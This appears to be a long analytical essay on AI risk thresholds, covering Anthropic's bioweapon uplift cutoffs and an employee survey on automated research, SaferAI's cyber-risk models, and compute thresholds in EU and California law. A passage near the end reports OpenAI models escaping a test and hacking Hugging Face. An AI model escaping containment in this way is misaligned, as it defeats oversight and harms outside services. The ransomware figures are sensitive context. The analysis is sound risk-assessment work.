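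Opus 4 crossed the upper line on one of the two virology tasks. Sonnet 4 fell between the lines on both, where Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Anthropic had set its threshold at matching the experts. Both models did better than that, but Anthropic considered the test saturated because Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model with the lighter safeguards, had also beaten the experts. The threshold may have been too low, but here Anthropic's judgment overrode it in favor of fewer restrictions.

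These results also depend on a judgment about how many tries to allow. If tries at the second virology task are independent and equally likely to succeed, a 72% chance of at least one success in five implies about 22% per try. Judged on single tries, Opus 4 would be well below the 50% line. Allowing five tries may be more realistic because an attacker can ask again, but only if the attacker can recognize the correct answer.

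Deloitte's specialists also questioned the models at length, without a fixed cutoff. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but still made errors that would stop many attackers. Anthropic reported that several of its outside testers thought Opus 4's performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tested before.

Ho and Berg concluded that Anthropic was largely justified. They didn't think the available tests gave strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. A low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is hard to interpret because the tests omit much of the practical work and the equipment it requires. The danger was therefore plausible, and nobody could rule it out. They accepted that publishing some details of the tests might help an attacker, but saw no such reason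 to withhold the range of possible scores. They also observed that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, since finding a danger creates extra work and delay.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), published four months after the release, gives the severity of a possible attack and the falling cost of laboratory materials as reasons for the company's caution. It also discloses a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight participants that found no uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without AI, so the pilot provided little evidence about either AI or the difficulty of laboratory work. A footnote says that the size of the risk, "and even our ability to meaningfully estimate the magnitude", was debated inside Anthropic, a doubt that is hard to reconcile with a cutoff stated to one decimal place.

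### What other companies published

Righetti quotes OpenAI's 2025 warning that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. The word "meaningfully" leaves as much to judgment as "significantly" does in Anthropic's policy.

OpenAI's safety framework also sets a threshold in dollars. Righetti takes $100 billion as its definition of severe harm, about the yearly loss he estimates for his main scenario. His reviewers' median estimates imply 6,000 extra deaths a year, a loss of about $53 billion. A dollar threshold is more precise than an adverb, but whether a model crosses it can still depend on whose estimates a company uses.

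By Ho and Berg's count, automatically graded questions made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's published biological tests, compared with 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. Anthropic reported ten tests for Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for its o3 and o4-mini models. Ho and Berg found no published information about biological tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Anthropic's cutoffs are easier to criticize partly because the company published them.

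### The 2026 policy

Anthropic replaced its policy on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, explain that the old version implied the company would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. The new version drops this. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would let less careful competitors take the lead. It also argued that the old thresholds created a bad incentive, because declaring that a model had crossed one could require very costly safeguards or even a pause. This gives a company a reason to interpret borderline evidence as showing that a model is below the threshold.

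The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping the level 3 safeguards, from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also promises a risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and its reasons for continuing to develop and release them. Williams and Freund first disliked the change but came to see it as more honest than a promise the company might not keep. They still worried that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. The policy requires an independent review only if a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed a significant part of the report before publication.

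Anthropic kept the multiplier but changed its role. In the company's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, the table of test results lists 2.8 as the threshold for level 3 and omits the 5. For Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, the table gives the old result for Opus 4, because Anthropic had not repeated the trial. The company now applies the level 3 safeguards to every model at least as capable as Opus 4, and reserves the expensive trials for weaker models that might need less protection.

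One of those weaker models, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 76% on a virology task whose threshold in the table is 80%. That is 5% below the threshold, closer than Opus 4 had come in the planning trial, but Anthropic kept the lighter safeguards for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic weighs several tests together, so the two cases are not strictly comparable. Still, a reader can't work out from the published numbers how close to a threshold a model has to come before Anthropic applies stronger safeguards.

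Anthropic says on its policy page that its risk reports "quantify risk", but the overall ratings in the February report are phrases. Anthropic rates the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". These phrases are as vague as other verbal probabilities, but they are easier to recognize as opinions than the 2.8 multiplier was.

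By July 2026 Anthropic was openly stating its uncertainty about the threshold. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say "with full confidence" whether a model can significantly help people make known weapons. The company treats Opus 5 as though it can, and adds that the exact answer matters less once the safeguards for the dangerous case are in place. This avoids the problem with the 2.8, because the decision to apply the safeguards no longer depends on a number that nobody can measure well. It does not help with the next threshold up, where Anthropic does not yet assume that Opus 5 has the capability.

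### A survey of 16 employees

The same shift from tests to opinion is easier to examine in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, because outsiders reviewed the evidence in detail. In its February report, Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate the company's AI research. One internal test had a cutoff of 0.6, which its designer had set by judgment, and Anthropic considered a model scoring below it clearly not equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, and it was at or near the top of the scale on most tasks in another set of tests.

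Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical employees whether Opus 4.6, with three months of improvements to its tools, would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher. According to the report, none of them thought so. They said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know the organization well enough to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

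METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey could not justify how heavily Anthropic relied on it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so 16 people who each saw a 40% chance would have given the same answer as 16 who each saw a one-in-1,000 chance. A company that wants to call a catastrophic risk very low needs to be able to tell those two groups apart.

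Five of the 16 employees had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question as intended. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but pointed out that people may give more reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey. Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk, so it would not have found out if any of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction.

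The survey's wording may also have affected the answers. Employees were told at the start that the survey was a main input for ruling the next safety level in or out, and the label above the most important question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR had another doubt because programmers in its own trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. That kind of error would make a model look more capable, so not all of the survey's faults would lower the estimate of risk.

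METR also objected to the threshold itself. If AI did all the programming and ran every experiment while people only chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously without full automation, and a survey about replacing researchers would not detect it.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed without such outside evidence. It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "<1% chance".

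Anthropic gave METR access to unpublished material, including the survey questions, and deleted nothing from the review, although their agreement allowed Anthropic to veto publication. METR wrote a second version of the review that anticipated corrections to the risk report, such as an acknowledgment of the employee who never directly answered. METR (2026) recommends reading the original version, which reviews the report as Anthropic first supplied it.

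### A new definition for novel weapons

Anthropic's higher biological threshold concerns novel weapons, which could do far more damage than COVID-19. In February 2026, the test was whether a model could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team develop and use such a weapon. By July, it was whether a model could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team would no longer need to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

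Anthropic changed the threshold when its models were getting close to it. It wrote that its conclusion about Claude Mythos 5 was "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, on the August 2026 risk report, notes that the company again accepted that its models might provide significant uplift but concluded that they did not meet the new definition. Under the February wording, that admission would have come close to conceding that the models had crossed the threshold, depending on how destructive the resulting weapons could be.

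The new wording is more specific, and a company can at least describe what evidence would satisfy it. But it covers only one way a model could be dangerous, which is by substituting for scarce experts, as the blogger Zvi objects in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A model that makes an existing team of specialists three times as fast, for example, might replace none of them and still make a weapon much more likely. Rewriting the definition can also change a company's conclusion about a model when its test scores have stayed the same.

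Anthropic also relied on its judgment about Mythos 5 when it assessed a later model, Opus 5. Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on automated biological tests and did slightly better on some. Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in this field, so it concluded that Opus 5 did not cross the threshold either. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5, the comparison does not support its conclusion about Opus 5.

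### The Mythos 5.1 decision

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the next model, Claude Mythos 5.1. It found modest gains over Mythos 5, but also weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It applied the same additional restrictions on biological research that it had chosen for Mythos 5.

The scores behind this came from small panels. Two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it zero, so the median equals the two higher scores, while the average is a third lower. Biologists gave a median of 2, which on the scale means saving an expert meaningful time and filling gaps in neighboring fields. Those who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than Mythos 5, even though Anthropic considered Mythos 5.1 somewhat more capable.

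The evidence included tests as well as opinion. In one automated test, Anthropic compared the model's work on a sequence design problem with that of 57 skilled people. In another exercise, five biologists worked with AI specialists for 16 hours on defenses against engineered pathogens, and independent experts graded the results to see whether such teams could match leading specialists. But only an expert can assess most of the weaknesses that Anthropic gave as its reasons, such as poor strategic judgment.

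Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably did not cross the threshold, but they were uneasy that so much depended on possibly fewer than ten experts. They also suspected that the design test underestimated the model. The human participants had up to three hours, while the model could use about $50 of computing, much less than a specialist's time would cost. A larger computing budget might have produced a better score, and Anthropic could check this by plotting the score against spending.

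These reviewers had no access to unpublished results, so they could not check the experts' full reports or the grading. Anthropic had let outside groups examine an early version of the model for some other dangers, but it disclosed no comparable assessment for chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers' agreement therefore shows only that the published reasons support the conclusion, not whether the unpublished evidence does.

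### A rating that Anthropic corrected

In its August risk report, Anthropic revised an earlier judgment. According to The Next Web, the company found that its filters against biological weapons had been off from May 2025 to April 2026 for contractors who rate and test its models, which affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had not considered these contractors as a source of risk in its February report. It now says it should have rated the risk at that time as low instead of very low.

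A review by another Claude model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Employees read those 62 and a sample of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but says the discovery makes it more likely that there are other unknown problems of this type.

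A more accurate uplift ratio would not have prevented this mistake, because the February assessment left out a route by which people could use the models without filters. An uncertainty range around 2.53 would not have revealed that omission either.

In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating to reflect uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Senior employees disagreed about the decision. The Next Web adds that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports but has not done so.

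## Nine models of AI-aided cyberattacks, with human and simulated experts

Anthropic's thresholds concern what a model can do, while SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, tries to estimate how much harm would follow, in dollars per year. In their paper on the method, Murray and colleagues hope to be able to say, for example, that if an AI scores above a certain level on a test, they are 90% confident that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion.

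Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from an amateur's phishing emails to spying by a leading state's best hackers. They work in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.
2. Divide each scenario into the four factors of the invented example: attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage. Here the chance of success is itself a product of several steps, such as breaking in and spreading to other machines.
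3. Estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose a test of AI ability to go with each factor.
5. Ask experts how the factor would change if attackers had an AI that could pass the test up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation, which produces a range of yearly losses.

The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

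### What goes into a $102 million baseline

The scenario they document most fully concerns ransomware. Gangs of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies through flaws in public-facing software, steal data, encrypt the company's systems and demand payment. Without AI, the most likely values give

*10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million a year*

The damage figure comes mostly from industry surveys, but the number of gangs depends on several assumptions. The researchers start with about 700 groups that rent ransomware from its developers. They assume that 200 of these are gangs of the right size and that 40% of those attack companies of the right size. They then assume that 40% of the remaining gangs both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw, which leaves about ten. Other sources they cite found data theft in 83%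 to 96% of ransomware cases. Those figures include cases of theft without encryption, so they aren't directly comparable, but replacing the second 40% with 90% would give 21 gangs and double the yearly loss.

The 200 attempts are a compromise between three estimates: 150 from the amount of work a gang can do, 350 from records of past successes, and 400 from how often a gang needs to get paid to stay motivated. The two higher estimates assume that 10% of attempts succeed, but the probabilities of the model's steps multiply to 6.4%. At that rate, the two estimates would be about 550 and 625.

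The researchers compared the baseline with an outside figure. Their ten gangs have 100 members in total, out of roughly 3,000 people they think work in this business. Scaling up to all 3,000 implies about $600 million a year in ransoms, not far from the $813 million that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted for 2024. This supports the combination of attempts, success rate and ransom, but it doesn't test the figure of ten gangs, because the percentages that reduced 700 groups to ten cancel out when the researchers scale back up.

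### From a test score to a real attack

The researchers considered more than 20 tests of AI hacking ability and chose two. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that people reported for rewards. The researchers might ask an expert, for example, how likely a gang is to spread through a company's network if the gang's AI can solve every Cybench puzzle up to a particular one.

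Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data link a score on either test to any factor in the model. The mapping from scores to factors is therefore a judgment, and the whole estimated effect of AI depends on it. Such mappings can vary widely. In an earlier SaferAI study, two panels of human experts estimated the chance that someone would succeed in developing malware with AI, given a 25% chance without it. Lorenz and Fritz later put the same questions to two panels of language models. For an AI that could solve the hardest puzzle, the four panels' average estimates ranged from 38% to 82%, or about 1.5 to 3.3 times the chance without AI.

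Some factors have little to do with either test. The researchers concede that this is probably true of ransom size. They use Cybench for it because the test includes cryptography puzzles, and better encryption might strengthen a gang's position in negotiations.

Someone also has to decide what level today's AI has reached, which is difficult because AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. With help from language models, the researchers ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest. The best AI agent they knew of had solved tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, whose ranks add up to 113. The researchers then added ranks starting from 1 for as long as the total stayed below 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, and the next would bring the total to 120, so they put the agent at level 14. This treated it as able to do the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of those and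 three much harder ones. Counting solved tasks would have put the agent at level 5, and going by its hardest success, at level 41.

The human experts had considered only five of these tasks, so the researchers rounded the agent's level down to the nearest of the five. They rank that task 13th in their explanation but 16th in their list of tasks. If 16th is correct, the task is above the agent's level, and the next of the five below it is ranked 3rd. The human estimate for "current" AI would then describe a much weaker system.

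### Nine experts for one scenario

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. They followed the IDEA procedure. Each of its two rounds required 50 estimates from each expert and covered only the ransomware scenario for smaller companies. The process took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

Much of the discussion was about how criminals would behave, which a test of hacking ability can't settle. Some experts expected AI to bring new gangs into the business. Others replied that the main barrier is trust, not skill, and that LockBit, once the leading ransomware service, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. AI could also automate the slowest technical work, but gangs might not want to attack more often if that attracted the police.

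The researchers checked whether experts who disagreed with the group also reported more uncertainty. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of the expert's best guesses from the group average. A correlation near 1 would mean that the expert's ranges consistently widened as the guesses moved away from the average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so stated uncertainty tracked disagreement only loosely. This doesn't measure calibration, because the whole group could be wrong, but the weak correlation is a reason not to give experts extra weight just for sounding sure. One expert also gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI.

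Experts disagreed far more about counts and damages than about probabilities, and they disagreed more about these quantities when the AI was more capable. Part of the reason is that a probability can't exceed 100%, whereas the number of gangs has no such limit. Before AI, the five attack steps whose success rates the experts estimated each succeeded between 50% and 80% of the time, so raising all five to 100% would multiply the chance of a successful attack by only 9.2.

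Each run of the simulation takes all its answers from one randomly chosen expert. This keeps each expert's views together, whereas Bates's simulation of Carlsmith's argument mixed different people's answers. It also lets one expert dominate the average. If eight experts expect AI to double the losses and the ninth expects a hundredfold increase, the average is a 13-fold increase. The human panel's results are lopsided in this way, with an average above the middle half of the simulated outcomes.

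### Simulated experts for the other eight scenarios

Repeating this process for every scenario would have taken thousands of estimates, so for the other eight, the researchers instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts: a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The instructions gave each persona a background and a bias. The defender, for instance, makes conservative estimates of what attackers can do, and the compliance officer is averse to risk. Some of the variety of opinion on this panel therefore came from the researchers' own instructions. One human expert then checked all the answers for implausible values.

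The simulated experts answered the same ransomware questions as the nine human experts. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If a panel's figures for gangs, attempts and damage are each 54% lower, the total it gets by multiplying them is about a tenth as high. The two panels' estimates of the total uplift differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases.

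The close agreement on probabilities is less reassuring than it looks, because both panels saw the baseline values, and a baseline of 70% or 80% leaves little room to disagree about an increase. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, possibly because their personas were too similar. For some factors, the simulated experts expected less uplift from an AI that could do a harder task than from one that could do only easier tasks, although the instructions said that the more capable AI could do all the easier tasks too.

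Even so, the simulated panel's range for ransomware losses with the AI of late 2025 runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. Murray and colleagues think the simulated estimates of total risk may be systematically too low. The other eight scenarios have no human panel for comparison, so nobody can tell by how much their estimates may be too low.

### Why AI appeared to reduce two risks

The AI of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. It lowered them for espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts explained these decreases by saying that current AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers, but part of the decrease came from how they expressed their uncertainty.

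For quantities, the researchers turn each expert's answers into a probability curve with this average:

*average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6*

Suppose the baseline number of attacks is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 0 to 100. The average is (0 + 40 + 100) / 6 ≈ 23. A simulated expert predicts that AI will help attackers a little and gives 12 as the most likely number, with a range of 6 to 18. The average is now (6 + 48 + 18) / 6 = 12. The most likely number has risen by a fifth, but the average has fallen by almost half because the expert's range leaves out the small chance of a very high number.

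The researchers found that the simulated experts often replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones. They saw this with individual factors in several scenarios where total risk still rose, so it probably also made some of the increases look too small. Asking for a multiplier to apply to the whole baseline range, instead of a new number and range, would avoid this problem.

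### Dividing up the increase and the uncertainty

To find out which factors caused the changes, the researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. In the invented example, multipliers of 1.5 for attackers and 2 each for attempts and success raise the figure from $10 million to $60 million. The change in the number of attackers adds $5 million if it is applied first and $20 million if it is applied last. Its Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order, which is $11.7 million, or 23% of the increase.

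When factors multiply, logarithms make the order irrelevant:

*attackers' share = ln 1.5 / (ln 1.5 + ln 2 + ln 2) = 23%*

Attempts and success get 39% each. If AI also halved the damage per attack, the logarithm for that factor would be negative. The researchers then divide each logarithm by the sum of the absolute values, which gives 16%, 28%, 28% and −28%. These percentages don't show how big the total change was, so a factor can have a large share of a tiny increase.

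No factor contributed most in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker never contributed most. AI seemed to help most with breaking in, running malicious code and doing the final damage, but the pattern varied widely between scenarios. Many of the negative shares probably reflect the narrower ranges, so these results are weak evidence about where AI helps attackers.

A different tool, Borgonovo's delta, shows which factors contribute most to the uncertainty. It measures how much the whole probability curve for yearly losses changes when the analyst learns one factor's true value:

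*delta = half the area between the old curve and the new one, averaged over the factor's possible values*

Delta is 0 if learning the factor changes nothing, and it can't exceed 1. Suppose there will be either 10 or 20 successful attacks, each costing either $1 million or $3 million, and all four combinations are equally likely. The total is then $10, $20, $30 or $60 million, with a 25% chance of each. Learning that there will be 10 attacks leaves only $10 and $30 million, at 50% each. All four probabilities change by 25 points, and half of the total change is 0.5. Learning the cost per attack also gives 0.5. By contrast, the Sobol index, which measures only variance, is 29% for the number of attacks and 64% for the cost. Delta reflects any change in the probabilities, but it doesn't depend on how many dollars separate the outcomes.

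In SaferAI's models, all four factors had broadly similar deltas, and none accounted for most of the uncertainty. Better data on just one of them would therefore leave the range of losses wide. Neither tool measures uncertainty about the equation itself or about how the researchers matched tests to factors.

### What the models leave out

Murray and colleagues discuss the limits of their models at length. Some omissions make the estimates too high and others too low.

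| Simplification | Likely effect on estimated losses |
|---|---|
| Defenders don't respond to AI-aided attacks | Too high |
| Every attacker has full access to the AI, despite its safeguards | Too high |
| Experts estimate averages and may neglect rare disasters | Too low |
| Entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack are missing | Too low |
| The four factors don't influence one another | Either |
| Each baseline's reviewer saw the finished numbers first and may have anchored on them | Either |

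The researchers left out defenders because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster. They left out safeguards because users were still finding ways around them, but they suggest that a later version could account for safeguards by multiplying by the chance of getting access.

When SaferAI presented the models online, one reader objected that the factors obviously influence one another. If AI doubles the success rate, the models double the losses. But easier profits could also attract twice as many attackers, which would quadruple the losses, or victims could improve their defenses until the success rate fell to its original level. SaferAI agreed that this was a serious weakness, but was unsure whether experts could estimate such links accurately enough to improve the models.

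The same reader thought that experts would be more accurate if they studied an AI system in detail and estimated the yearly damage directly. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and are less likely to picture different scenarios from one another. Older research on elicitation also favors breaking questions up. But SaferAI conceded that combining the narrow answers might lose whatever accuracy they had gained. The reader answered that if experts agree about the steps and still disagree about the total, they must disagree about the model, and the organizers' choice of model hides that disagreement. SaferAI had not tested direct estimates, for lack of time and money, but hoped to collect both kinds and use the direct ones to correct the detailed ones. The gap between Kokotajlo's two answers about Carlsmith's argument suggests that the comparison is worth making.

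### The same questions for other language models

In 2026, Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware study with two other language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Each run took about 11 minutes. The GPT-5.1 run cost $11, and the Claude Opus 4.1 run cost $76.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested such panels on questions with known answers. They hid an AI agent's score on a cybersecurity test and asked the panel to predict it from other agents' scores. The two models' average errors were between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the other agents' average. When Lorenz and Fritz also hid the names of the agents and the tests, the predictions got much worse, which suggests that the panels had been using relevant knowledge. However, the panelists' ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test. Predicting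 one test score from others is much easier than predicting crime from a test score, so good results on the first are only weak evidence of accuracy on the second.

On the ransomware questions, the simulated panels' estimates were close to the humans' for probabilities but not for counts. The table gives each panel's median answers for an AI that can do the hardest task. The last column shows the yearly loss calculated from those two medians, with the success rate and damage kept at their baseline values.

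| Panel | Gangs | Attempts per gang | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | $102 million |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | $430 million |
| Nine human experts | 30 | 400 | $610 million |
| Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | $8.1 billion |

The two simulated panels differ by a factor of 19. Their written reasons don't explain the gap, since both mention the same obstacles, such as police action and a crowded market, about equally often. The bias also has no simple correction, because SaferAI's simulated experts gave lower figures than the humans for such quantities, while Opus 4.1 gave much higher ones.

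Another disagreement came from a misunderstanding. SaferAI's question about ransoms mentioned an average payment of $550,000 and a 30% chance that a victim pays. The humans started from $550,000, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. The one Opus 4.1 persona that had started from the higher figure cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing the others' answers, explaining that it "was an outlier on the high side", so the discussion made the panel more unanimous but less accurate. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert's estimate for the weakest AI was within 6% of $550,000.

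The choice of language model affected the answers more than the choice of persona did. In the first round, answers differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model, and by 4.8 between models given the same persona. After the panelists had seen one another's answers, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round answers and by the disagreement between language models. SaferAI's estimates for eight of its nine scenarios come from a single language model, so their ranges don't include disagreement between models.

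## Computing-power thresholds in AI law

Lawmakers can't measure an AI model's risk directly, so several have based rules on the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, which the developer can estimate fairly well before anyone tests the model. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties above 10²⁵ operations, and California's threshold is ten times as high, at 10²⁶. Choosing the thresholds and deciding which operations count still require judgment.

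### Where the figures came from

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order contains no explanation of the figure, which was to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the leading model of the time, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold was about five times as high. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the order set a threshold of 10²³, a thousand times lower.

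Negotiators for the European Parliament, the member states and the European Commission agreed on the 10²⁵ threshold in December 2023. The Commission explained that it would cover the most advanced models at the time, GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini, because nobody yet understood their capabilities well enough. This explanation gives a reason to regulate those models but no estimate of how risk changes at 10²⁵. The Act's preamble calls the threshold "initial" and describes computation as one of several rough indicators of what a model can do.

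In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which combined the 10²⁶ figure with a training cost of $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. President Trump revoked the federal order in January 2025, but California kept the 10²⁶ figure in its next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release from July 2025, credits the bill's new transparency rules to recommendations from experts Newsom had convened.

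### What the thresholds do

Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Its developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act's timetable let the Commission start fining companies a year later, up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also apply the duties to a model below the threshold, or change the threshold without new legislation.

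SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers must publish a report on each new model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out the law, still list which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how it works. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also covers the laws on advanced AI that New York and Illinois have since enacted.

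The compute threshold is only one of the definitions that decide what SB 53 covers. After OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the company asked California to strengthen the law, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law had not covered the incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

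In Congress, the argument is about whether a threshold of 10²⁵ operations is now too low. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to a draft federal bill that would treat models above that level as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as calling the bill "Anthropic-written" and predicting that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports him as saying that the leading models take about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

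Figures from Anthropic complicate that argument. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, adds that an Anthropic employee confirmed that the count includes later stages of training. Another user replied that the company's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶. If California counts operations the same way, most of the 2026 models fall below its threshold. Raising a federal threshold to 10²⁷ would exempt even more of them.

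### Estimating a model's training compute

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives the standard estimate:

*training operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens*

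A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes

*6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴*

That is 63% of the EU threshold and 6.3% of California's. The same model would reach 10²⁵ with about 24 trillion tokens.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Entering all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model above the EU threshold.

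The other common method starts from the hardware:

*training operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved*

If 6,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second run for 30.4 days at 40% of that speed, they also perform about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An outsider who knows the number of chips and the dates still has to guess what percentage of peak speed they reached. A guess of 50% gives 7.9 × 10²⁴. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept both methods and allow an error of about 30%, too small to move this example across the threshold.

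### What counts as training

Both estimates cover only pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns from a large body of text. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for solving them. They may also train on synthetic data, which is text written by another model, or use distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The next table applies each of these methods to the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model has 400 billion parameters, and generating or scoring a token takes two operations per parameter.

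| What is counted | Operations | EU threshold of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.63 × 10²⁵ | Below |
| Pretraining, plus generating and learning from 7 trillion tokens in reinforcement learning | 1.02 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| Pretraining, plus the larger model writing 5 trillion of the training tokens | 1.03 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| Pretraining, plus the larger model scoring all 15 trillion tokens as a teacher | 1.83 × 10²⁵ | Above |
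| The same distillation, plus the teacher's own pretraining on 15 trillion tokens | 5.43 × 10²⁵ | Above |

The 70-billion-parameter model performs the same number of operations in the synthetic data and distillation rows as in the first row. Only the accounting for the larger model changes. None of the totals reaches California's threshold.

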